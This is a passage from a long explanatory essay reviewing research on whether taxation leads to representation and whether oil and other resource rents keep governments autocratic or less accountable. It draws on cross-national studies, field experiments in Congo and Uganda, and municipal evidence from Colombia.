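Most of this evidence comes from Europe and its colonies. *The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time* (Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues, 2026) compares 31 premodern societies from a wider area, some at several dates, for a total of 40 cases. They include Athens, Rome, Angkor in Cambodia, Teotihuacan in Mexico and the Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) of North America.

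Each case got an autocracy score from 0 to 6, based partly on texts and partly on buildings. A large palace and monuments to a ruler raised the score, while a council house or an open square where people could gather lowered it. The researchers scored "external" finance by whether a ruler had royal estates, used slave or forced labour, controlled mines and controlled long-distance trade. They scored "internal" finance by whether there were taxes on labour and production, and formal marketplaces, which are easy to tax.

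External finance accounted for 54 percent of the variation in autocracy scores, compared with 11 percent for population size. Feinman and colleagues call finance the strongest indicator, although by their own figures ritual did slightly better, at 59 percent. (Autocrats tended to hold spectacular ceremonies with themselves at the centre, which may be more a symptom of autocracy than a cause.)

The data support the claim that rulers with independent income tended to be autocrats better than the claim that taxation led to representation. Internal finance alone had a weaker link with shared power, because every society in the sample taxed its people somehow. Feinman's popular article *Democracy Depends on Broad-Based Taxation* makes the broader claim. It presents reliance on taxes or on external revenue as the strongest predictor of how power is shared, and describes representation as a consequence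 of taxation.

Even that is only a correlation. A king who already has absolute power can seize the mines and force people to work his estates, so autocracy may produce external income rather than result from it. The measures also overlap, since a society with royal estates and forced labour is already rather unequal in power. Thirteen of the 40 cases come from four places, including seven from Rome, so the study has fewer than 40 independent examples. The researchers also knew the theory when they coded the societies they specialised in. Some cases don't fit the pattern, such as Athens, which owned silver mines and relied on slaves yet scored as fairly democratic. The study is mainly valuable for showing that the association extends well beyond Europe.

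### Ross's test

Michael Ross, an American political scientist, tested the argument on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 in *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?* (2004). He distinguished two versions. In the first, people demand a say when taxes take more of their income, which he measured by tax revenue as a share of GDP. In the second, they demand a say when they pay more for the government services they receive, which he measured by tax revenue as a share of government spending.

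A made-up country with a GDP of 100 shows how the two measures can come apart.

| | Tax revenue | Government spending | Tax as share of GDP | Tax as share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 20 | 20% | 100% |
| Higher taxes, all spent on services | 30 | 30 | 30% | 100% |
| Same taxes, spending cut to repay debt | 20 | 16 | 20% | 125% |
| Same taxes, oil money doubles spending | 20 | 40 | 20% | 50% |

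If the first version were right, the situation in the second row should bring pressure for democracy. But Ross found that countries did not become more democratic when taxes rose relative to GDP. They tended to do so when taxes rose relative to spending, as in the third row. He concluded that people object less to taxes than to paying taxes without getting enough back.

The result fits the American case, in which lightly taxed people rebelled. It also suggests how oil could protect a government that still collects taxes. In the last row, people pay as much as before but get twice as much for it. Foreign aid or borrowing would have the same effect while the money lasted.

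Ross's second measure has its own problems. Spending includes palaces and secret police as well as clinics, so it is a poor measure of what people think they are getting. The ratio of taxes to spending also rises when a government in financial trouble cuts its budget. Many governments made such cuts during the debt crises of the 1980s, when falling wages and lost jobs gave people other reasons to want a new government. The economic crisis may have caused some of the democratic change that followed, rather than how much people were paying for public services.

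## Do oil and mineral revenues keep governments undemocratic?

Ross's work on oil led him to study taxation. Specialists on the Middle East had argued since the 1970s that oil money made governments independent of their citizens, and in 2001 he tested whether this was also true in the rest of the world. Political scientists still disagree about the answer, sometimes after analysing the same data.

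### From Iran to a general theory

The idea of the rentier state goes back to Hossein Mahdavy's 1970 essay on Iran. He defined such states by the large payments they received directly from foreign people, companies or governments. According to Smith and Waldner's critical survey of the field, *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Mahdavy wrote mostly about economic development and turned to politics only at the end. He observed that a government with oil could grow without taxing its citizens, so it was independent of them and had more money to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents.

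Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani built this remark into a theory in 1987. They described "allocation states", whose main job is to hand out oil money rather than collect taxes. Writers of this school reversed the American colonists' slogan to "no representation without taxation".

Most of the early evidence came from case studies of Middle Eastern countries that had long been autocratic. These studies did not compare them with countries that had no oil, so they could suggest that oil helped a monarch stay in power but not that it had produced the monarchy. Oil did not always keep autocrats in power, either. The Shah of Iran fell in 1979 despite his country's plentiful oil, and the sociologist Theda Skocpol linked his fall to his lack of allies in any social class. Terry Lynn Karl even argued that oil had helped to end military rule in Venezuela and then to keep the country democratic for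 decades.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the idea in 113 countries over the same years as his later study of taxation. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, outside the Middle East as well as within it. Exports of other minerals showed a similar pattern, but exports of other commodities did not.

Ross tested three explanations and found at least limited support for each. Governments with oil might keep taxes low and win support through patronage, meaning jobs and favours for people who back the regime. They might spend the money on larger security forces. Or oil might make a country richer without the social and cultural changes that usually come with growth and encourage democracy. Ross treated low taxes and patronage as one explanation, although a government can hand out jobs without cutting taxes.

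His measure of oil reliance, fuel exports as a share of GDP, was also a problem. A country that exports $1 billion of oil scores 50 percent if its GDP is $2 billion, but only 5 percent if its GDP is $20 billion. Poor countries therefore tend to look more reliant on oil, and they may be undemocratic for other reasons. Later researchers, including Ross, preferred to measure the value of oil produced per person.

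### Two centuries of data

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made the best-known criticism of the theory in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They suspected that the differences between countries that earlier studies had blamed on oil had other causes. They collected data going back to 1800 and used a method called country fixed effects. The following made-up example, with democracy scores from 0 to 100, shows how the method works.

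| | Score in 1970 | Score in 2000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with oil | 20 | 30 | +10 |
| Country without oil | 35 | 70 | +35 |

The 15-point gap between the two countries in 1970 could come from oil, but it could just as well come from religion, geography or colonial history. Country fixed effects remove all such lasting differences by comparing each country only with its own average. Year fixed effects remove changes that all countries share, such as a worldwide move towards democracy. The estimate then depends on whether countries became more or less democratic relative to the others as their oil income changed. If the first country had an oil boom after 1970, a researcher using this method would attribute to oil the 25 points by which it fell further behind.

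Fixed effects cannot control for a factor that changed at the same time as oil income. For example, a country might have found oil just as a foreign power began to arm its ruler.

Haber and Menaldo applied the method to 163 countries and found no resource curse. In their main estimate, more oil was associated with slightly more democracy. They also examined 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, one at a time. Democracy seemed to fall as resource income rose in only eight of them. The two rose together in 19, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

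Their use of fixed effects does not by itself explain this result. Silje Aslaksen had also used them a year earlier and estimated that a 10 percent rise in oil's share of GDP would eventually lower a country's political rights score by about half a point on a seven-point scale.

In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data. They objected first that the study of the 53 countries had no control group, so it could not show whether those countries would have become more democratic without oil. In the example above, the country with oil gained 10 points, but the country without oil gained 35. When Andersen and Ross compared the oil producers among the 53 with the rest of the world, they found that both groups had become more democratic since the mid-1970s, but the producers by much less.

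This objection does not apply to Haber and Menaldo's main estimate, which included countries without oil. The problem with that estimate was that they assumed oil had the same effect in every period since 1800. No country produced oil before 1860, and none produced as much as $100 worth per person in a year (in 2007 dollars) until 1918. Four countries reached that level in 1949 and 49 did in 2006. Most of the two centuries therefore provide almost no information about oil's effect.

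Andersen and Ross split the more recent data at 1980 and calculated how often dictatorships became democracies. They counted a country as an oil producer if its yearly output was worth more than $100 per person, then repeated the calculation with a $500 threshold.

| Yearly chance of becoming a democracy (percent) | Without oil | With oil |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980, threshold $100 | 1.67 | 1.74 |
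| 1981–2002, threshold $100 | 3.70 | 1.56 |
| 1940–1980, threshold $500 | 1.66 | 1.90 |
| 1981–2002, threshold $500 | 3.51 | 0.74 |

Before 1980, oil made no visible difference to how often dictatorships became democracies. After that, dictatorships without oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of oil producers, and at nearly five times the rate of the larger producers. At the post-1980 rates, a dictatorship without oil had about an even chance of becoming a democracy within twenty years, while a large oil producer had about a 14 percent chance.

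At the $100 threshold, the rate for oil producers hardly changed after 1980. The gap opened because other dictatorships began to fall much more often, as a wave of democratisation swept Latin America, eastern Europe and parts of Africa and Asia. Oil seems to have sheltered governments from that wave. Among the larger producers, though, democratisation also became rarer than before 1980.

### Why the 1970s might matter

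For most of the twentieth century, a few large Western companies, known as the Seven Sisters, controlled the oil of most exporting countries and kept much of the profit. In the 1970s, governments took over the companies' local assets or forced them to accept worse terms. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. Many rulers then received the money through national oil companies, whose accounts they could keep secret. Andersen and Ross think this allowed autocrats to withstand the democratic wave, though they say they cannot prove it without better data on nationalisation.

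The oil price also jumped in 1973–74 and 1978–79, which makes it hard to tell how much nationalisation mattered. Suppose the profit on a barrel rose from $2 to $10 while the government's share rose from 50 to 98 percent. The government's income would rise from $1 to $9.80 a barrel. With the old share it would still have reached $5, so the higher price would account for a fivefold increase and nationalisation for nearly doubling that. Autocrats might have become almost as secure if the companies had kept their half of the profit.

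Andersen and Ross tried every second year from 1976 to 1990 as the dividing line and found a clear negative effect of oil for every choice from 1982 onwards. These tests address the possible objection that they chose 1980 after seeing where the lines on the graph moved apart. The size of the effect is much less certain. A rise of $2,618 in oil income per person (one standard deviation in their data) lowered a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 with the data split at 1980, and by 4.7 points with the split at 1984. They consider even the larger figure too low, because it averages dictatorships with democracies, where oil appears to have little effect.

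### Counting what governments receive

Most of these studies measured how much oil a country produced, but the theory concerns how much money its government receives. Haber and Menaldo had figures on the share of government revenue that came from resources, though only for 18 countries. That share also doesn't show how much money a government receives. Two governments might each get half their revenue from oil, with one receiving $200 per citizen and the other $20,000. They depend on taxpayers to the same degree, but the second can afford far more patronage and police.

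Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2014), in *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy*, used a new dataset of government revenue in more than 150 countries from 1990 to 2010. They counted natural-resource revenue as non-tax revenue, even where a government collects it as tax, as Norway does. They then estimated how likely an otherwise average dictatorship in the developing world was to become a democracy. The last column below shows what their yearly figures would mean over twenty years.

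| Non-tax revenue (percent of GDP) | Chance of democracy in a year (percent) | Chance within 20 years (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 58 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 45 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 27 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 8 |
| 30 | 0.12 | 2 |

In 2008 non-tax revenue was around 2 percent of GDP in Mozambique, 10 percent in Malaysia, and 20 percent in Gabon and Chad. The estimates are imprecise, but the difference between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be noise. The yearly chance could plausibly be as low as 1.9 percent when non-tax revenue is 2 percent of GDP, but it is unlikely to be higher than 1.3 percent when non-tax revenue is 20 percent.

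The bigger doubt again concerns fixed effects, which in a study of regime changes can draw only on countries that changed regime during the period. Prichard and colleagues had 29 of these, and hardly any were large resource producers. Saudi Arabia, exactly the kind of country the theory is about, drops out because it stayed autocratic throughout. Among the 29, higher non-tax revenue still appeared to make democracy less likely, by a similar amount, but the result was no longer statistically significant. The figures in the table come from a method that keeps all the countries, so lasting differences between them could explain part of the pattern.

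The same problem came up when the researchers studied democracy scores instead of regime changes. A plain fixed-effects model showed no significant effect of non-tax revenue, while two methods better suited to slow-moving data did. In one of these, extra non-tax revenue worth 10 percent of GDP was associated with a democracy score about 15 points lower on a 100-point scale. That method cannot show whether the revenue weakened democracy or democracy changed the revenue, and the researchers found signs of influence in both directions.

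In the final version of *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy* (2018), Prichard, Salardi and Segal called their findings the strongest evidence so far of a political resource curse. They thought the curse worked slowly, and that oil mattered more than other minerals because governments are better at turning oil wealth into public revenue. Ross (2015) had also narrowed his earlier claim about oil and minerals to a curse from petroleum "under certain conditions".

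The results for taxation were much weaker. In the 2014 estimates, higher tax revenue was associated with more democracy in some models and less in others, and often there was no clear association. If oil kept governments undemocratic mainly by freeing rulers from the need to tax, we would expect taxes to show a clearer effect of their own. The results fit at least as well with the explanation that rulers use oil money to pay for supporters and police.

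Dom (2018), in *Taxation and accountability in sub-Saharan Africa*, found better evidence that taxation has an effect by measuring whether citizens could hold politicians to account instead of whether the country was a democracy. In 47 African countries between 1980 and 2015, accountability was higher where governments collected more tax, especially taxes on income, which people notice more than taxes added to prices. To check that taxes were the cause, Dom used changes in tax revenue that followed shocks to export prices and exchange rates. This works only if such shocks affect accountability through taxes alone. That is doubtful, because a currency crisis also raises food and fuel prices and may lead people to protest whatever they pay in tax.

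### The Gulf and everywhere else

Smith and Waldner argue that the resource curse, if it exists, is almost entirely confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They think researchers have mistaken a particular set of events in the Middle East and North Africa for a worldwide effect of oil.

The lists of producers partly support this. In 1970 eleven countries produced more than $500 worth of oil per person, and eight of them were in the Middle East and North Africa. The others were Gabon and two countries that were already democracies, Trinidad and Venezuela. The group later became more varied, but much of the best evidence for the curse still comes from a few neighbouring countries that also share a religion, a language and a history of foreign protection.

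Oil producers in other regions have followed different paths. Latin America's have become democratic since the early 1980s, and *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, drawing on work by the political scientist Thad Dunning, reports that dictatorships there were more likely to democratise if they had oil. Dunning suggests that the rich in very unequal countries resist democracy because they expect poor voters to tax them, and that oil weakens their resistance by giving those voters another source of money. In Africa, most producers moved towards democracy and then stalled or slipped back. In Southeast Asia, some producers remained dictatorships while others, such as Indonesia, democratised. Smith and Waldner think that the institutions a dictator has built and the groups that support him explain these differences better than oil does.

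Waldner and Smith's most original objection, in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, is that oil helped decide which of the small territories on the Arabian Peninsula became independent states. Territories that did not become states are missing from every dataset of countries.

Suppose that the peninsula had ten small monarchies, five with oil and five without, and that none of them would ever have become a democracy. The five with oil became independent, and larger neighbours absorbed the five without. Elsewhere there were ten dictatorships with oil and ten without, and half of each group democratised. A researcher counting the surviving states would find that five of the fifteen dictatorships with oil democratised, compared with five of the ten without. Oil would seem to cut the chance of democracy from a half to a third. If the data included the five absorbed monarchies, the rate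 would be a third in both groups, and oil would seem to make no difference.

When Waldner and Smith corrected for this bias in the real data, they found that oil had a "negligible" effect on how long autocracies lasted. But any correction depends on an untestable guess about how the missing territories would have developed. Oil may also have preserved some tiny monarchies without preventing democracy, since they would have been no freer if Saudi Arabia had absorbed them. *Colonial origins of the resource curse* applies the argument to Brunei, on the island of Borneo, so oil may have determined which states exist elsewhere too.

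Prichard and colleagues repeated their analysis without the Middle East and North Africa and reported that their main results held, which suggests that the Gulf monarchies did not create the whole pattern. This is the best reply to Smith and Waldner, but it is not decisive because the remaining estimates still rely largely on comparing countries that differ in many other ways.

### Dictatorships and democracies

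Some of the disagreement comes from conflating the claim that oil turns democracies into dictatorships with the claim that it helps existing dictatorships last. Ross's early work did not separate the two, because either effect could produce a link between oil and low democracy scores. Most large producers were already very undemocratic when the oil money arrived, so their scores could not fall much further.

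The evidence favours the second claim. Jay Ulfelder's 2007 study followed individual dictatorships over time and found that those more dependent on resources were less likely to become democracies. Prichard and colleagues found the same for non-tax revenue, but saw no significant effect on whether democracies survived. Oil has probably made dictatorships less likely to give way to democracy since about 1980. The Gulf monarchies are the clearest cases, and there is considerable doubt about how far the effect extends beyond them.

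An individual dictator can still lose power. The Shah did, but an autocratic Islamic republic replaced him, so Iran's revolution does not count as a move to democracy in these studies. The studies also do not show whether a longer-lived dictatorship neglects its people, since they measure only how rulers gain and lose power.

The reassuring result for democracies is based on few cases, because few democracies have relied mainly on rents, and Norway was a democracy long before it found oil. Prichard and colleagues estimated that a democracy with 90 percent of its revenue from taxes had less than a 1 percent chance of becoming a dictatorship in a given year. With only 20 percent from taxes, the chance was about 7 percent, but the margin of error ran from close to zero to 19 percent.

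Oil may also make elections less competitive without ending them. Ellis Goldberg, Erik Wibbels and Eric Mvukiyehe studied American states from the late 1920s onwards and found that those with more oil and coal wealth had lower taxes, and that their sitting governors won by larger margins.

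## Is tax money watched more closely and spent better than rents?

Smaller studies can isolate the effect of taxation better than comparisons between countries. In some, a lottery decides who faces a tax, and researchers record whether those people take more interest in how the government behaves. Others compare how towns use extra tax revenue with how they use extra oil money.

### A first tax in Kananga

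Kananga, a city of about a million people, is the capital of the Congolese province of Kasaï Central. In 2015 the national government split up the country's provinces, and Kasaï Central lost its diamond-rich territory. Provincial revenue fell by 40 percent, according to the finance minister. The governor turned to a property tax that officials had never tried to collect from ordinary households. Most owners owed about $2 a year, roughly a day's income for a typical household.

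For *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, Weigel (2020) worked with the government to turn the campaign into an experiment. A lottery decided which neighbourhoods would get tax collectors in 2016 and which would wait. Collectors went door to door, wrote a tax number on each house, asked for the money and printed a receipt for anyone who paid. Violence later prevented interviews in one district, which left 356 neighbourhoods to compare. In neighbourhoods assigned collectors, 11.6 percent of owners paid, compared with 0.1 percent in those assigned to wait.

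Weigel used two activities to measure whether people also took more interest in the government. The province held five public meetings with its finance minister, and it asked for anonymous written evaluations, which people had to take to a locked box downtown. Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income in motorcycle taxi fares and lost time.

| Share taking part (percent) | Untaxed neighbourhoods | Taxed neighbourhoods |
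|---|---|---|
| Attended a meeting | 17 | 21.5 |
| Submitted an evaluation | 9.9 | 12.3 |
| Did either | 16 | 21 |
| Did both | 3.5 | 6.2 |

(The share doing either is lower than the share attending a meeting because the government cancelled the later meetings, so about a third of the sample never had an invitation.)

The 5-point rise in the third row is a 31 percent increase, though the true rise could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 8 points. The effect showed no sign of fading over the eight months that passed, on average, between the tax campaign and the measurement.

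In taxed neighbourhoods, 86 percent of participants had not paid the tax, but neither had about 88 percent of all owners, so non-payers were not especially likely to take part. Households that the collectors had registered were about 4 percentage points more likely to take part than households they had missed. Among registered households, whether they had paid made no visible difference.

Weigel thinks people were mainly bargaining. About a third of the comments at the meetings explicitly tied future tax payments to better government. One resident asked why people should pay when the government did nothing about the erosion threatening their neighbourhoods. People who hadn't paid could bargain by continuing to withhold the tax. People who had paid also took part, and Weigel counts this against the bargaining explanation because they had nothing left to withhold. That seems too strict, since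 the tax is due every year and they could withhold the next payment.

He also considers whether the campaign simply convinced people that the government was now capable enough to be worth lobbying. Residents of taxed areas did come to think it knew more about taxpayers and collected more revenue. But people who had several visits from collectors were no more active than those who had one, and people living just across the street from a taxed neighbourhood were no more active than other untaxed residents.

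The experiment measured what citizens did, not how the government responded, so we don't know whether any roads were repaired as a result. Writing for ICTD, a research centre on taxation, Weigel and Elie Kabue Ngindu, a research manager in Kananga, note that most residents had never faced a formal tax before, and that the response might wear off as they get used to it. They add that three quarters of those who attended the meetings were men, and that women in taxed households may bear much of the cost with little influence over what the government offers in return.

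For every 100 households, the campaign raised less than $40 and led roughly five more people to come forward with demands. Weigel suggests that rulers who dislike such demands may prefer taxes on trade and consumption, which people pay through higher prices and hardly notice.

### Why losing money might make people angry

In 2012 almost $20 million of foreign aid disappeared from the office of Uganda's prime minister. Donors cut $300 million in payments, but few Ugandans protested. In the same year the town of Lira stopped collecting rubbish from its market, where traders paid fees to the town. They dumped buckets of stinking refuse outside the city hall, and collection soon resumed. Martin (2016), in *Taxation, Loss Aversion, and Accountability*, uses these stories to introduce her experiments on whether people are less tolerant when officials misuse tax money. (The traders also had rubbish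 piling up next to their stalls, so the stories alone don't prove much.)

Martin ran two games with real coins in Kampala, Uganda. In the tax game, the organisers gave a player called the Citizen 1,000 shillings and took 500 back as a tax. They doubled the tax and gave the 1,000 to another player, the Leader. In the grant game, the Citizen received 500 shillings and paid no tax, and the organisers gave the Leader 1,000. In both games, the Citizen then had 500 shillings, and the Leader decided how to divide the 1,000 between them. A dissatisfied Citizen could pay 100 shillings to make the Leader lose 400.

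Citizens punished Leaders even though they had no financial reason to, since nobody received the money that the Leader lost and the two players never met again in the game. In the grant game, the minimum that a Leader had to give to avoid punishment was 408 shillings on average. In the tax game it was 460, about 13 percent higher. Among wage-earning men aged 20 or older, the average minimum was 30 percent higher in the tax game, at 470 shillings compared with 362.

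Martin expected a stronger effect in this group because these men had more experience of paying tax. Until 2006 every adult man in Uganda owed a "graduated tax" and could go to jail for not paying it. The group must have been fairly small, though, since there were only 296 Citizens and nearly half of all the players were 18 or 19.

Her explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys a gain of the same size. For example, a woman might earn 1,000 shillings and pay 500 in tax, while a man earns 500 and pays nothing. The government has 500 to spend on services for each of them, but officials steal 200 of each 500 and provide services worth 300. Both end up with 800 in money and services. The woman compares this with the 1,000 she earned and sees a loss of 200, while the man compares it with his 500 and sees a gain of 300 that could have been 500. If losses count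 twice as much as gains, the theft bothers her twice as much as it bothers him.

People might instead believe that leaders have a stricter duty to be fair with tax money. Martin tested this in 2013 by adding an Observer, who paid no tax but could pay to punish the Leader. If people did believe this, Observers should have been stricter in the tax game, but their average minimum was 390 shillings there and 393 in the grant game. This suggests that people don't get especially angry about the misuse of other people's taxes. If they behave the same way outside the laboratory, a government that taxed only a few companies could not expect much public anger on the companies' behalf.

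In a survey in nine Ugandan districts, Martin also showed people pairs of invented officials accused of embezzlement and asked which one should face punishment. They picked officials accused of stealing taxes 62 percent of the time and those accused of stealing donors' money 42 percent of the time.

An earlier experiment in Indonesia produced less clear results. *Keeping the Public Purse* (Paler, 2013) used a public awareness campaign with 1,863 people to compare how they reacted to taxes and to windfalls. According to the Center for Global Development's announcement of a talk Paler gave on the work, *Do Aid or Oil Revenue Windfalls Really Undermine Accountability?*, people who pay taxes are more motivated to monitor and punish governments. Martin's account is more cautious. She writes that taxation made people more willing to pay for information about the government, but not more politically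 active in general. It made them more willing to act against the sitting government only if they were already active and knew little about how it spent its money. FORRT, a network that promotes reproducible research, lists a check that reproduced seven of eight claims from the study's data and code, so the summaries probably don't differ because of errors in Paler's calculations.

### People who also watch the oil money

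The largest study of the question found that people were as ready to act to have oil and aid money monitored as they were for taxes. In *Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes* (2019), De la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues ran the same experiment on representative samples of people in Ghana and Uganda. About half of the participants took some action to have government spending monitored. Their actions were modest. They signed petitions and donated money, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Taxation without representation* (2017).

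The politicians the researchers asked saw no difference either. They included more than 500 members of parliament, according to a 2018 draft, *On Revenues and Accountability*. If politicians don't expect more trouble over tax money than over rents, fear of trouble gives them no reason to be more careful with it.

De la Cuesta and colleagues suggest two reasons for this result. Many people in poor countries pay most of their tax through VAT, which shops include in their prices, so they may not think of themselves as taxpayers. People may also feel that all public money is theirs, wherever it comes from. Hidden taxes can't be the whole explanation, because the 2017 version found no difference among the taxpaying, wealthier and better-educated part of the sample.

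Martin then joined three of the researchers to study the second possibility. De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Owning It* that people make demands on a government when they feel its money belongs to them. Paying tax can create that feeling, but other things may too. They tested this in Kampala with 1,032 Citizens playing a game like Martin's, varying where the Leader's 1,000 shillings came from and what Citizens heard about it.

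| What happened to the Citizen | Change in the minimum share that the Citizen would accept (shillings) |
|---|---|
| Paid a tax into the fund | +42 |
| Heard that half of the oil money belonged to him or her | +44 |
| Heard that half of the aid money belonged to him or her | +40 |
| Heard that oil money belonged to all Ugandans | Almost none |

Telling people that a definite share of the money was theirs had about the same effect as actually taxing them. A general statement that it belonged to all Ugandans, which is much closer to what constitutions and politicians usually say, had no effect. This is one argument for paying citizens a dividend from public wealth.

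Ownership may not explain all of these results. In the oil experiment, Citizens who heard that they had a share punished more, but they did not report a clearly stronger feeling that the money was theirs. The researchers blame a crude four-point scale. In the tax and aid experiments, which used a finer scale, the reported feeling accounted for about half of the effect on punishment.

*Owning It* also reports a survey experiment with 2,514 people across Uganda. Interviewers told some of them how much oil or aid money the government had received and what it could have bought for their households. This made people more willing to put pressure on their leaders. But the interviewers gave them new facts as well as a sense of ownership, so they may have been reacting to the shock of the amount.

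Rulers can try to persuade citizens that resource money isn't theirs. Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, has called the country's oil reserves "my oil". De la Cuesta and colleagues point out that such talk may lower what people expect to get from the money and so weaken their demands.

### Can these results all be right?

Much of the disagreement can be explained by whether people had just faced a demand for money or had only heard where public money comes from. In Kananga, a collector knocked on doors, and in Martin's game, the organisers physically took coins from the players. The people surveyed in Ghana and Uganda were told that some money came from taxes, oil or aid. A visible demand for money may change how people behave even if telling them that the money came from taxes does not.

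Martin's survey about corrupt officials seems to be an exception, because it also only named the source of the money and still found a 20-point gap. But her respondents had to choose between two officials, which can turn a slight preference into a large difference. If everyone thought stealing taxes was only a little worse, everyone would pick the official who stole taxes, yet they might be equally willing to sign a petition about either theft.

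Neither loss aversion nor bargaining easily explains every study. Loss aversion doesn't easily explain the Kananga results, because most of the people who came forward had not lost any money, although they may have feared losing some later. Bargaining can't explain the results of Martin's game, because Citizens couldn't refuse the tax and never met the same Leader twice. Probably both motives exist, and a tax that people can evade triggers both.

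If a government gave up taxes, its citizens would no longer have a payment to withhold, but they could still feel that the rents belonged to them and be angry if officials stole the money. That anger might lead them to sign petitions or vote against the government.

### What Colombian towns bought with taxes and oil

Closer monitoring is useful only if it improves what governments do. Many studies have found that outside money does little for local public services and often increases corruption, but they don't show whether the same officials would have wasted tax money too. To find out, Martínez (2016), in *Sources of Revenue and Government Performance*, compared the two kinds of revenue in Colombia, whose 1,100 municipalities help to run schools, health care and water supplies.

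A well-run town might both collect more tax and have better schools, so Martínez looked for changes in revenue between 2005 and 2011 that towns had not chosen. A national agency reassesses property values in different towns in different years, and towns have little influence over the timing. Each reassessment sharply raises property tax revenue. Oil towns also receive royalties, a fixed share of the value of the oil that companies extract there, and these rise and fall with the world oil price.

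| | Extra property tax | Extra oil royalties |
|---|---|---|
| School enrolment | Rose | No gain |
| Water quality | Improved | No gain |
| Chance that all poor residents had subsidised health insurance | Rose | No gain |
| Number of schools | Rose | No gain |
| Chance that the mayor was found guilty of misconduct and removed | Possibly fell | Rose |
| Chance of a protest about local services | Possibly rose | Possibly fell |

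The law required towns to spend oil royalties on education, health and water until they met certain targets, but let them spend property tax much more freely. That should have favoured royalties in this comparison, but Martínez reports that an extra peso of property tax improved services at least ten times as much as an extra peso of royalties. The exact ratio doesn't mean much, because the effect of royalties was close to zero and sometimes negative.

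Martínez found that differences in how readily towns spent the two kinds of money couldn't explain his results. A cautious mayor might have held back oil money because a high oil price may not last, which makes it risky to hire teachers with the proceeds, whereas a property reassessment raises revenue every year from then on. But oil towns saw no benefit from their royalties even after seven years. Extra property tax also improved services in the towns that received royalties, so the results don't just reflect a difference between two types of town.

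The evidence that taxpayers' vigilance made the difference is weaker. The results on protests point in the expected direction but could be due to chance. More royalties also mean more to steal, and national investigators may pay particular attention to oil towns, so the removals could have increased even if voters cared equally about both kinds of revenue. Mayors could not stand for re-election, so any pressure from voters would have had to come through protests, the elected council or complaints to investigators.

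A Brazilian study by Lucie Gadenne, as reported by Martínez, supports the main finding. It found that towns improved their school buildings and equipment after joining a programme to modernise tax collection, while extra transfers from outside had no such effect. However, towns chose whether to join, and mayors who volunteer to improve tax collection may be more likely to improve schools anyway.

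Royalties are sometimes spent well. Álvarez, Castañeda and Hofstetter (2025), in *Spreading Jam Across the National Toast*, cite research from Peru which found that royalty-funded spending stimulated local economies and made households better off. They also cite a study which found that Colombian royalties did more for household welfare after a 2012 reform required towns to propose specific projects and get a board's approval before spending the money. How a government controls its spending may therefore matter as much as where the money comes from.

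### What happens to taxes when royalties change

Álvarez and colleagues used the same reform to study whether towns with more royalties collect less tax. Before 2012, eight of Colombia's 32 departments, with 17 percent of the population, received about 70 percent of the royalties. The finance minister said all the jam was in one corner of the toast and he wanted to spread it, and Colombians over time came to use "jam" to mean political favours. The reform cut the share going directly to producing regions from 80 to 28 percent and gave more to poor areas.

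For each peso of royalties they gained, towns collected nearly one peso less in tax than they otherwise would have, so their total income hardly changed. Towns that lost royalties collected more tax, but not enough to make up the loss. To separate the reform's effect from the efforts of individual mayors, the researchers used the amount the new formula should have given each town instead of relying only on what it actually received.

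Mayors in Colombia seem to have treated royalties as a chance to tax their voters less. This is a problem for the simplest version of Olson's model, in which a ruler who cares only about money goes on taxing after he strikes oil. Taxes are unpopular, and a mayor who can pay for the same services without them has a reason to collect them less strictly. These elected mayors behaved as the theory of the rentier state assumes governments do.

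The size of the effect is less convincing. In towns without oil, gas or coal, average royalties rose by about 100,000 pesos per person after the reform, but average tax revenue also rose, from 97,000 to 179,000 pesos. If royalties had replaced taxes one for one in the average town, tax revenue would have almost tripled without the extra royalties, which is hard to believe. The estimate may be right for the towns whose royalties followed the formula most closely but much too high for the others.

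Álvarez and colleagues point to a similar pattern in recent work on Brazil. Towns that lost transfers built up their ability to tax, while towns that gained them mostly spent more and did not step up tax collection. Kananga's government also turned to its residents for taxes only after it had lost its diamonds. Together, the cases suggest that governments can start taxing again when rents disappear but may be slow to replace the lost money.

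### From towns to rich countries

The local evidence closest to the case of a rich, well-run state comes from Norway, and it doesn't support the idea that rents are worse than other revenue. According to Martínez's summary, Lars-Erik Borge and two colleagues found that the hydropower income some Norwegian municipalities receive made public spending less efficient, but by less than increases in other revenue did. Earlier work by Borge and Jørn Rattsø did find that property taxes made local services more efficient. So a visible tax may make services more efficient even in a rich country, without rents being unusually harmful there.

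People in rich countries pay far more tax than people in Kananga, so they have more reason to care how the government spends it. But they may notice the tax less, because employers usually deduct income tax before paying workers, and prices include VAT. If people respond mainly to taxes they notice, a $2 bill at the front door could provoke more questions than a much larger deduction from a salary. Dom's finding that accountability in Africa rose more with income taxes than with less visible ones fits this idea, though it is weak evidence about countries where almost everyone has paid tax for decades.

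Distance from the government may matter too. Kananga's residents dealt with officials who worked in the same city and would spend the money there. Weigel and Kabue Ngindu note that people may find it harder to know whom to hold responsible when a tax goes to the national government and only part of it comes back. A taxpayer in a large country can see that her street needs repair, but she can't easily tell whether her taxes should have paid for it.

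Local studies also leave out some of the worst things that rents can pay for. A Colombian mayor with oil money does not command an army or write the election law, and a national agency can remove him from office. A president with oil money may control the army, the election law and the agency. The results from Colombian towns could therefore understate the political damage that rents do to a whole country. But national governments might waste less of the money, because they usually have better accountants and more experienced staff than small towns.

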